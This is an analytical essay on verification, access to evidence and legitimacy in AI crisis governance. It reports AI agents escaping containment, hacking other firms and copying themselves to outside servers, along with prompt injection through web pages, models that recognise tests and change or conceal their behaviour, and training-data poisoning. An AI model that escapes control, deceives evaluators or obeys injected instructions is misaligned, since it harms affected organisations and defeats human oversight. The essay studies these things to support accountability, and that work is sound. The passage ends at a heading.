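# Third-party verification and civil society access to data in AI crisis governance

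## AI crises and the people who hold the evidence

An AI crisis is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or threatens harm so serious that the people in charge must decide faster than ordinary procedures allow. Crisis governance means the powers, bodies and procedures that governments and companies use to prepare for, respond to and learn from such events. A government might make a decision as drastic as shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on, or blaming a foreign state for an attack. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually holds most of the evidence for such decisions.

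Under one proposed remedy, independent people would check the developer's evidence, and researchers and civil society would see whatever part of it is safe to share. Civil society here means non-governmental organisations, journalists, academics and community groups that act outside government and business. The proposal rests on a claim about legitimacy, the quality that gives the people affected by a decision good reason to accept the decision-maker's authority. Whether they do accept it is a separate, empirical question.

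CalMatters (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

### Three routes into a crisis

In March 2026 the London policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how governments might prepare for an AI crisis. The paper describes three ways such a crisis could arise, taken from the International AI Safety Report of 2025.

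The first is malicious use, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. A possible example is the cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the prime minister told MPs the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible.

The second route is malfunction, in which the system does harm that no user intended. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) described this as a loss-of-control scenario. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous,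 general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

The third route, systemic failure, arises from society's dependence on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine several major AI providers failing at once and causing banks, hospitals and food distributors to fail too. They expect the routes to interact. A cyberattack, for instance, might set off a market panic.

Outsiders can struggle to tell which route a crisis has taken, or whether AI was involved. In November 2026, Americans had trouble catching flights, sending emails and logging into bank accounts. Federal officials attributed the disruptions to separate technical failures. Lawmakers doubted this explanation and asked for transparency, the Los Angeles Times reported, but nobody had publicly established that AI played a role.

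Even when AI is plainly involved, distinguishing malfunction from malicious use depends on private records. Three American agencies made this distinction in voluntary guidance of October 2026, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an attacker gave the agent an instruction, perhaps by hiding it in a web page the agent would read, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. An outsider who sees only the damage cannot tell which occurred. The company running the agent normally holds the record of what the agent read and did.

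### Who acts, and what each can see

| Actor | Part in a crisis | What it can see without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pauses the model, cuts off users, repairs the fault | Already holds the logs, internal test results and unreleased models |
| Safety institute (a public body that tests advanced models) | Helps diagnose the fault, advises ministers | The behaviour of models on public release |
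| Regulator | Enforces whatever law applies | Published documents and complaints |
| Emergency authority | Keeps hospitals, power and transport running | Outages, injuries, failed payments |
| Foreign governments | Defend their own networks, negotiate | Damage at home, and what their intelligence services collect |

All of these actors except the developer see the damage far better than its cause. Britain's AI Security Institute has more expertise than most such bodies, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute is not a regulator and has worked through voluntary cooperation. It therefore has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the two disagree about a risk. Most of the leading models also come from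 firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, so in a crisis that began at one of those firms, Britain would be one of the foreign governments in the last row.

Regulators with jurisdiction may not be much better placed. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to evaluate private models independently or compel disclosure. They add that the £100 million Britain first committed to its institute, over two years, is less than major developers spend in a week. More money would help with computing power and expertise, but it would not give governments the legal authority they lack.

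California has gone further than most governments by requiring large developers, under SB 53, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters, only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" qualify. The California Legislature exempted the reports from public-records requests. Emergency officials may therefore learn things that journalists and academics cannot, and their information comes from the developer's own account.

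Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that third parties look for unusual patterns in AI models' behaviour through public-facing interfaces, much as financial regulators monitor market behaviour before they inspect a firm's books. They concede that this gives only partial visibility. Such monitoring would have been of little use for the agents of 2026, which escaped from test environments that the public could not observe.

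In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped the spread that same evening by buying a domain name. He could do so because WannaCry ran on its victims' machines, where anyone with the skill could copy and study it. When an AI model runs in its developer's data centre, the people it harms have traces of what it did, but not the model or the record of its instructions.

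Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe a harder case, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers would stop it. The cloud company might notice only a new customer. A government would probably hear of the escape only if the developer noticed it and chose to report it. In rating governments' readiness for various scenarios, the team judged existing institutions less able to improvise a response to loss of control than to biological or cyber threats. That result is tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, none of them more than twice.

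### Four factors, and powers prepared in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues think an AI crisis could break the deadlock in international negotiations if governments prepare for it. They studied the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and the COVID-19 pandemic to find out what preparation should involve. In their view, four factors determine how far a crisis leads to effective governance.

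Framing comes first, meaning whether people understand the event as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that calls for exceptional measures. Next is authority. Crises concentrate power in a few officials or experts, who can act quickly where others recognise that power as legitimate and get stuck where others contest it. The third factor is the existence of pathways, such as laws, forums and emergency procedures, because a crisis speeds up the use of these things but rarely creates them. Finally, enough of the important actors must have an incentive to keep the reforms going after public attention has moved on. (In their conclusion the authors count five conditions, having added technical innovations to the list.)

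Evidence matters most to the first two factors. During the 2008 financial crisis, officials understood well enough how trouble spread from bank to bank, and central banks and finance ministries had the standing to act. During the pandemic, governments disagreed about where the virus came from and treated expertise as partisan, while the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement. The paper treats the pandemic as the failure that AI governance must avoid. An AI crisis in which only the developer knows what happened seems likely to cause similar disputes.

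Three cases chosen for their variety can suggest such a pattern but hardly establish it. Wilkinson and colleagues also judge success by whether a crisis produced durable rules, and they decline to say what good rules would be. The response to the 2008 crisis did well by that test. Yet they note that many poorer countries, which also suffered from the crisis, had little say in the rules that followed. Those countries may have accepted the new order without having much reason to. When Wilkinson and colleagues call an authority legitimate, they mostly mean that others recognise it, which is an empirical matter separate from whether others have good reason to do so.

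Their main proposal on authority is that governments draw up emergency powers in advance, to take effect automatically under specific, pre-defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly on reasonable grounds, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open international channels. To prevent misuse, their proposal would also subject the powers to scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency requirements. Their stated aim is to avoid a regime of exception that escapes democratic accountability. Accountability here means that an actor must inform a forum about its conduct, answer questions and face judgment. Such forums include parliamentary committees and courts that review emergency orders.

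UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a November 2026 proposal that would let state officials order a halt to a model if they had "compelling evidence" that it was about to cause a catastrophe, or that people were in serious danger of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, pending judicial review, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. An investigation would follow every order. Legislators would have to approve the proposal before it became binding.

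The weak point in both schemes is the trigger. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Setting thresholds would not be enough. Developers have published their own, for dangerous capabilities that oblige them to take extra precautions, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. If only the developer can tell, the developer in effect decides when the government's emergency powers begin. A government could tie the trigger to something everyone can see, such as deaths or a power cut, but by then the harm has happened. Courts would face the same difficulty, because a judge would have to weigh "compelling evidence" that one of the parties had produced.

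### Verification, and what may be shared

Wilkinson and colleagues do mention a remedy. Under the heading of technical intervention, they list six things that developers, providers and regulators must do, including "ensure access and verification mechanisms". Subsections follow on kill switches and circuit breakers, rapid-response teams, monitoring, and investment in new technology, but there is none on access and verification. (Forensics and attribution, also on the list, has no subsection either, although the paper later covers attribution between governments.) Wilkinson and colleagues therefore don't explain who would verify what, or with what right of access.

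The omission may reflect the authors' view of what is possible. They believe that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and that comprehensive monitoring will remain politically infeasible until a crisis exposes the harm done by secrecy. They call their whole approach second-best. Still, if powers take effect only when a trigger is met, someone must be able to confirm that it has been met, and the authors themselves argue that a crisis is a bad time to build an institution from scratch.

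Verification is the checking of a claim against evidence. It is third-party verification when the verifier neither made the claim nor depends on those who did. People often use the word interchangeably with evaluation, audit and transparency, though these differ. Suppose a developer announces that no agent reached the internet during a test. That is transparency, and readers must take the company's word for it. An evaluator would study what the agent can do, perhaps by placing it in a sealed environment many times and counting the escapes. An auditor would compare the company's containment procedures with a written standard. To verify the announcement, somebody independent has to obtain the network records of that test and look for outside connections. Real audits often include some checking of this kind, but excellent procedures alone do not show that the announcement is true.

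Wilkinson and colleagues also ask companies to close, or at least reduce, unnecessary information gaps, and to commit to sharing intelligence "that does not have national security or competition implications". Their examples are indicators and methods of explainability and transparency, public-benefit applications, and legal interpretations of data protection. None of these seems likely to help an official decide whether to shut a model down. The official would more likely need attack logs, details of the weakness that an agent exploited and the results of dangerous-capability tests, but nearly all of that information has security or competition implications, and often both.

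The paper also proposes trusted emergency channels between companies and governments, which could presumably carry more information, and suggests anonymised or aggregated reports where competition is an obstacle. But its dividing line is much stricter than the usual definition of non-sensitive data, which is information whose release would not *materially* endanger security, privacy or legitimate trade secrets. Almost any fact about an advanced model has some implication for competition, but far fewer would do real damage if released. The commitment also does not cover restricted data, which is unsafe to publish but which approved people could see under conditions.

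Most of this sharing would take place among companies and governments. The paper mentions that news media and independent bodies might help form an early common account of a crisis. It names civil society organisations for only one task, helping people prepare through scenario exercises.

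## Why verification and public access might be conditions of legitimacy

Wilkinson and colleagues say little about what would make an emergency decision deserve acceptance. The argument that it needs independent checking and public access has four premises:

1. Emergency decisions about AI bind people who did not consent to them.
2. Parties with an interest in the outcome hold the evidence on which those decisions rest.
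3. People have good reason to accept such a decision only if someone independent can check the evidence and the public can contest the result.
4. The public can contest the result only if it can see some of the evidence.

If all four are true, an emergency decision about AI is legitimate only if a third party can verify the evidence and the public can see the part that is safe to release.

The lack of individual consent does little by itself to show that an emergency order is illegitimate, since most people think a government may impose a speed limit without it. But ordinary lawmaking includes substitutes for consent, such as elections, consultations and parliamentary votes, and governments skip most of these when they issue an emergency order. The order may also affect people who never had a vote. If California ordered a developer to halt a model, a clinic in Kenya that relied on the model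 would lose it. A decision to do nothing also affects people, because they have to live with the risk.

The claim about interested parties is easier to support. A developer has reasons to play down a fault in its own model. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, records panellists' complaint that developers documented training data, limitations and tests in less detail as models grew more powerful. Governments have interests too. Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying, and Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* treats this as an example of officials drifting into censorship. A minister might use an AI emergency to silence critics or blame a rival state, so the government's evidence needs checking as much as the developer's.

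The argument depends mostly on the words "only if" in the third premise. They imply that even a wise and well-meant order is illegitimate if no outsider can check its basis. This is a stronger claim than that checking gives people *more* reason to accept a decision, which hardly anyone would deny. The case for the stronger claim is that people who cannot tell a sound order from a self-serving one have no reason to accept it beyond their general trust in whoever gave it. General trust is sometimes enough, as when patients take medicine on a doctor's word. But patients can also get a second opinion, and medical boards can take away a bad doctor's licence.

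### What each condition supplies

Political scientists have asked similar questions about the European Union, whose citizens have limited control over many of the people who govern them. In Fritz Scharpf's terms, decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect what people want and output legitimacy when they solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making process is open, accountable and competently run.

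In an AI emergency, officials have little time to ask people what they want, and many people had little say beforehand either. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes a crisis of "procedural legitimacy" in AI governance, in which the people affected by decisions lack meaningful influence over them. No one knows at the time whether the decision will work, either. The remaining basis for legitimacy is the process by which officials decide, and verification and public access are mainly ways of improving that process. Schmidt thought that a good process could not make up for failings in input (people's say in the decision) or output (its results), although a bad process could discredit both.

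Accountability is the most important part of the process here. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) divides it into information, debate and judgment, a scheme taken from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens (2005) notes that giving information after a failure or incident often includes giving justifications.

Verification gives the forum information it can rely on. Public access lets people outside government ask informed questions, which supply much of the debate. Judgment still requires a court, regulator or parliament with the power to impose consequences.

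Suppose a government halts a model after its developer reports that AI agents tried to copy themselves to outside servers. A verifier with the network logs could confirm the attempts, but could not tell from the logs whether halting a model that hospitals used to schedule operations was proportionate, or whether officials should have warned the hospitals first. Hospital staff and patient groups would know much more about that, but they could not tell from a published summary that the developer had left out an earlier escape.

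Verification and public access cannot replace each other. If the verifier reports only to ministers, the public has to trust the ministers' account of the report. Public access to unverified documents still requires trust in whoever selected them.

American regulation of medical devices that use AI combines verification with public access. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the manufacturer's evidence before a device goes on sale. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it. Rost rates the FDA's accountability "strong", the top of a four-point scale. That is one analyst's judgement, and FDA reviewers assess mostly narrow systems without the time pressure of a crisis.

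Rost also raises a difficulty for the "only if" premise. Recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and in Rost's view even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. If nobody can check the evidence about such a model, the premise seems to make every decision about it illegitimate, including a decision to leave it running. A more sensible reading is that the premise requires the best check available. The difficulty is also much worse for predicting what a model will do next week than for finding out what it did last night. A prediction depends on the model behaving naturally during the test, whereas an investigator can check past actions against network records, provided the model has not altered them.

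### Speed, and when each condition must hold

Checking takes time, and in an emergency a delay can kill people. If AI agents are spreading through hospital networks, an official should not wait for a verifier's report before cutting them off. But the premise requires only that someone be able to check the evidence, so the check can come after the official acts.

Governments can do much of this work before any crisis, just as they can draft emergency powers in advance. They can appoint verifiers and decide what those verifiers may see. They can also publish most of the rules and let the public debate them, because the rules need not describe any particular weakness in a model.

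During the emergency, officials need at least to write down what they relied on, and the developer must preserve its logs, so that verifiers can check the evidence later. An embedded evaluator, a verifier who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems, documents and staff, might confirm one or two decisive facts within hours, such as whether an agent is still active. The public needs to know that officials have used an emergency power, on what general grounds, and when the order will lapse, because nobody can contest a secret order. Full verification, and the release of whatever evidence is safe to publish, can usually wait until the danger has passed.

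Verification and public access can wait longer when officials can reverse the decision. A developer can restart a model if the evidence for halting it turns out to be poor, although patients who missed treatment while it was halted may not recover the lost time. A government that retaliates against the wrong country cannot undo the damage. Verification should come before irreversible decisions like this, and officials who can't wait for it should choose a milder measure if they have one.

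When the check comes later, people have only a provisional reason to accept the order, which is that somebody will examine the evidence and somebody will answer for the findings. If the examination never happens, that reason disappears. If it finds that the evidence was wrong, the order may still have been legitimate, because officials can act reasonably on evidence that later proves false. But they would have no grounds for keeping the order in force.

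### Courts, results and unelected critics

Courts and parliaments already oversee governments, with powers that third-party verifiers lack, but verifiers may still be needed because judges depend on the evidence that reaches them. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, largely on the military's word that it was necessary. In 1983 a federal court vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying the exclusion order, after researchers found government records showing that officials had withheld contrary intelligence from the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court had reviewed his case without an independent check on the government's evidence, and it took almost forty years for outsiders to see the files that supplied one.

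Trade secrets can cause the same problem without any emergency. Rost discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer kept the program's method secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify it. The court let judges keep using the program, with written warnings about its limits, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Journalists at ProPublica, who also lacked the formula, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

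The objection does show that verification can be done without a new institution. A court could appoint its own expert, or a parliamentary committee could demand the logs and hire staff who can read them. Either might satisfy the condition if it had access and could work fast enough.

Good results don't guarantee that the public will accept the power behind them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, illustrates this with the history of social media. The platforms gave many more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful, so the example leaves open whether good results are enough to deserve acceptance, as people who judge decisions by their results may think.

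People often cannot tell whether a crisis decision had a good outcome. Suppose officials order a halt to a model and no catastrophe follows. They may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Someone has to examine the evidence behind the order to judge which is more likely, so even a person who cares only about results has a reason to want verification.

This reply is a weaker argument for public access, because a trustworthy verifier could just announce the answer. The public needs to see more when people disagree about what a good outcome is. A shutdown might protect the banks but cut off software that some disabled people use to speak, and no verifier can settle how to weigh those effects.

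In practice, public access mostly means access for unelected organised groups. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that public challenge guards against errors and exclusions. For example, a majority may fail to recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group. In their account, effective challenge requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from sources independent of those in charge. They write mainly about companies' decisions, and they accept that some decisions should be more open to challenge than others. A campaign group, like a newspaper, needs no mandate to ask why officials halted a model, because the officials still make the decision.

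The objection has more force when unelected people gain the power to decide. The Just Security article calls for AI companies to set up independent bodies with binding authority. It was written by a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. The article acknowledges that Meta chose many of the Board's first members and is still its only funder, and that the Board needs more voices from outside North America and Europe. A body with binding authority would need some public authorisation before it could reasonably issue orders in an emergency.

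Even groups that only ask questions may represent the public badly. Cohen and Suzor note that a lack of money and technical expertise often keeps civil society groups out of technology governance. If governments open the evidence to everyone but don't help anyone use it, the best-funded organisations will probably benefit most.

### Panic, trust and what experiments can settle

Officials may also fear that disclosure will cause panic. If a regulator announced that a faulty AI model had corrupted several banks' records, customers might rush to withdraw their money. (Releasing details that an attacker could reuse is a separate danger.) Experiments on how authorities communicate bad news are relevant to part of the fear of panic.

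In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared vague messages about vaccines with open ones that disclosed either good or bad features. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance, and used representative samples totalling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take a vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the hesitancy that openness causes "reason-based", so authorities can still explain why vaccination may be advisable.

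Early in an AI crisis, officials may have little bad news to disclose because they don't yet know what happened. An experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues in December 2020 suggests that they can admit this with little harm. Some of the 2,165 participants saw a range of likely values for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness, which did not reduce their intention to take it. When the results later turned out worse than expected but still within the range, having seen the range partly protected their confidence.

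Neither experiment tested panic, since a participant reading about a vaccine cannot start a bank run. Petersen and colleagues also found that candour made people less willing to do what the authorities wanted. A regulator might therefore be right to wait a day while it secures the banks, if it commits to disclosing the problem afterwards. The results give much less support to indefinite reassurance.

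Openness does not reliably produce trust either. *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments run in both the Netherlands, with 381 students, and South Korea, with 279. The Dutch students read about local policy on air pollution, and the Koreans about national policy on identity theft. The first experiment gave students a complete account of how the government reached a decision. The second gave them a balanced description of a policy's strengths and weaknesses. The third gave them clear, timely information about a policy's results, with one group reading about good results and another about bad ones. Control groups saw no information. The students then rated the government body's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

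| What students read | Effect on perceived competence, South Korea | Effect on perceived competence, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Complete account of a decision | Fell by 0.93 points | No significant effect |
| Balanced description of a policy | Fell by 0.4 points | No significant effect |
| Bad results | Fell by 1.06 points | Lower than among students who read good results, but not significantly different from the control group |

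Ratings of benevolence and honesty did not change significantly in either country, and good results did not improve the Koreans' view of their government's competence.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that Koreans reacted more strongly because their culture is more accepting of hierarchy, so evidence that their government was fallible shocked them more. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the Dutch are more used to open government and critical news coverage. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, especially since the two countries' students read about different policies at different levels of government. The students also came from leading universities, and the Korean groups were small.

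Other research is mixed. A thesis by Ripamonti finds that observational studies often link transparency with greater trust, but that many of them measure both from the same source, which can inflate the link. Experiments give more ambiguous results. *Latent transparency and trust in government* starts from the idea that people might value a right to information even if they disliked what it revealed. In its two experiments, telling American adults about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, tended to leave their trust in government agencies unchanged or lower it slightly. *Transparency and trust*, which covers three experiments, calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that it does not raise trust, but people who find a government less transparent than they hoped may trust it less. This is close to Schmidt's view of process.

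All these experiments concern what authorities disclose or the public's right to demand disclosure. None tested whether people trust a government more once an independent verifier has confirmed its evidence, so they are of little help in judging the verification half of the argument.

These studies also measure trust and acceptance, whereas the argument concerns whether people have good *reason* to accept a decision. Korean students who read about a policy's bad results may have lowered their ratings because the results were bad, which is a sensible response. A convincing lie might have raised the ratings without giving the students a reason to think better of the government. The Living Library's *Does transparency lead to trust?* points out that citizens are sometimes better off not trusting their governments. If verification exposed a baseless shutdown order, trust in the government should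 fall.

Experiments can still test the predictions people make when they argue about disclosure. Petersen and colleagues' results count against an official's prediction that hiding bad news will preserve trust. The Dutch and Korean results give little support to a campaigner's promise that openness will win the public over.

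## What a verifier must be able to see

After an incident, a developer might announce that "the system was contained within an hour". An official deciding whether to lift a shutdown order would want to know if that is true. Nobody can check the statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify which system was contained, what counts as containment or when the hour began.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists four things that a checkable claim about an AI agent must specify:

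- the policy it refers to, including the version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The verifier must be able to obtain the records. Before anyone reads them, both sides should agree on the rule for when the clock starts. Otherwise, a developer that found an awkward connection 65 minutes after the first alert could move the start time ten minutes later.

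A checkable version of the announcement might read: "From 15:00 on 9 March, one hour after the first automated alert, no agent from test run 12, and no copy of one, sent data outside the test network or held a working password for another organisation's systems." This claim is much narrower than the original, and it could be true even if the agents had been loose for a week before the alert. A verifier can test it and tell the public what it leaves out.

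### The records and who holds them

| What the verifier must establish | Useful records | Who holds them | Why they might be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the hour began | Automated alerts, staff messages | Developer | Staff may have missed an earlier alert, or deleted it |
| Which agents were running | Logs of computing jobs, cloud bills | Developer, cloud provider | An agent may have started programs that the job log doesn't cover |
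| Whether anything left the test network | Network traffic logs | Developer, cloud provider | An agent may have found a route that nobody was monitoring |
| Whether agents could still enter other systems | Login and password records | The organisations attacked | They may keep poor logs, or be unable to tell an agent from a person |
| Whether a copy survived elsewhere | Customer and usage records | Other hosting companies | Nobody may know which companies to ask |

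The developer's own records can't support the claim by themselves. The developer's log would be the same whether every agent stopped at 14:50 that afternoon or one agent sent another message at 15:20 that the log omitted. A verifier who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Zhao uses this reasoning to prove that a verifier needs a record outside the audited party's control that would have captured the extra message.

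Contradicting the claim is easier, because one authenticated message from an agent at 15:20 is enough, even if half the other records are missing. If the evidence neither contradicts the claim nor covers everything the agents could have done, the verifier returns Zhao's third verdict, "undecidable", and names the record that would have settled the claim.

Outside records can also raise new questions. Zhao gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, intact log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and the verifier cannot determine which. Similarly, if an attacked company found that someone had logged in with a stolen password at 15:20, the verifier would still have to establish that it was the agent.

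The email case is invented, and Zhao has not tested the method on real audits. The proof also assumes that the independent record is accurate. Zhao counts a gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent, which seems reasonable when a firm checks one of its own tools. But in a crisis the whole company has an interest in the answer, so records from the cloud provider and the victims are stronger evidence than the company's own.

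Some evidence disappears before a verifier can ask for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank the evidence in an AI investigation by how fast it decays in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The contents of a chip's memory may last less than one request. Network traffic and the full text the model was working from are lost unless somebody records them at the time. Logs last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. The shortest-lived evidence therefore survives only if the developer was already recording it. The longer-lasting evidence is often the best guide to the cause, but it usually stays with the developer.

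A careful verifier might report that the records of the developer, the cloud provider and the attacked company show no agent activity after 15:00, but that nobody could check whether a copy was running elsewhere. This is less reassuring than "contained within an hour", but more useful to the official, who could allow the model back into service while hosting companies search for copies.

### What a sample of records can show

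Suppose the agents left 70,000 records, and the verifier has time to read 300. She picks them at random and finds no violations, such as an attempt to leave the test network. The records she didn't read could still contain violations.

If a share *p* of the records are violations, the chance that 300 random draws contain none is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. The verifier can therefore give 1% as a 95% upper bound on the share, because if the true share were higher, a sample of this size would catch at least one violation at least 95% of the time. But 1% of 70,000 records is 700, so her clean sample is compatible with about 700 violations.

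That may be good enough for a claim about rates, such as how often staff reviewed alerts on time, but it is a poor way to check a claim that a single event can refute. If the 70,000 records contained one violation, her sample had a 0.4% chance of including it, and she would have to read 66,500 records to have a 95% chance of finding it. For the containment claim, she would do better to run a computer search of every record made after 15:00 and read whatever it flags, although a search can miss a violation that nobody thought to look for.

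Even the 1% bound fails if the developer chose the sample, because the developer could have picked 300 clean records. It also fails if the log is incomplete, since the calculation covers only logged messages. Reading more records would not solve either problem.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the verifier can do | Claims it can help to support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Send the model prompts and read its answers | The model has a certain ability, or treats two groups differently |
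| Partial internals ("grey box") | Also see, for example, the probability the model gave each word, or its unedited reasoning | The model did or didn't mention in its reasoning that it was being tested |
| Weights and activations ("white box") | Examine, alter and retrain the model | The model shows internal signs of deception or a hidden aim |
| Documents, logs and staff | Read records and question employees | An event happened at a certain time, or the developer followed its own rules |

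A verifier may have access to documents, logs and staff but not to the model, or the reverse. Someone with every network log could check most of the containment claim without querying the model. The weights alone would not be enough to establish what the agents did on 9 March. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has proposed that incident investigators examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Interviews can also turn up records that the verifier didn't know to request.

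Writers use the labels for levels of access differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, for example, use "grey box" to mean access to logs and prompts but not to the model itself. An agreement that grants "grey-box access" should therefore list what it includes.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect of access with an imaginary assistant at a financial advice firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence. The advice firm has the logs and prompts but not the model. It can show, with medium confidence, that a corrupted document in the assistant's library does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator with only the assistant's answers can show that the pattern exists but not what caused it. By then the model's maker has updated it, so the regulator can't test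 the version that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a timestamped, verifiable link between a model's behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it, which they describe as a missing capability.

A verifier needs different access to check a claim about what a model is like than to check a claim about what it did. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and other governance documents increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot supply. These tests can measure bias, and a single success can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. But a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it, so good results can't show that a model has no hidden objective.

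This argument rules out proof, which verifiers rarely have anyway. If a model passes up a thousand varied opportunities to deceive, that is some evidence of honesty, unless the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives reason to worry about that exception. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment with its o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which they could not have done with queries alone.

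Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs 6.5% of the time that the model suspected a test but didn't say so. It mentioned its suspicion only 0.8% of the time. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning, its activations and versions with weaker safeguards, and to be able to retrain the model.

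Even with white-box access, a verifier can't be sure of detecting deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple classifiers trained on activations caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That rate would still mean about 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest responses, and a classifier that works on known kinds of deception may miss a new kind. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that methods for interpreting a model's internals are not yet mature enough to suffice on their own.

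### How much more access helps

Developers often resist requests for deeper access, so it helps to know when a verifier could manage with less. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits by training small neural networks as auditors. They varied how much access each network had to a model's internals, how many queries it could make, and the network's size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

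In one task, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, a common test of fairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for it. Additional queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

In another task, with 1,500 small models, the verifier had to determine whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. Access was decisive in this task, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most.

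In the remaining task, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one hidden layer made an important difference, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, deeper access did not always improve the results, but more computing power still helped.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a developer that won't reveal a model's internals might offer more queries instead. This seems reasonable for a routine fairness audit, but not when the verifier suspects the developer of tampering with the answers, since the additional answers would be just as suspect.

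The fairness and tampering results come from models far smaller than those in commercial use, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access. The study also did not vary access to documents and logs, so it doesn't show how many queries would make up for a missing network log. For the containment claim, probably no number of queries would.

### Levels of assurance

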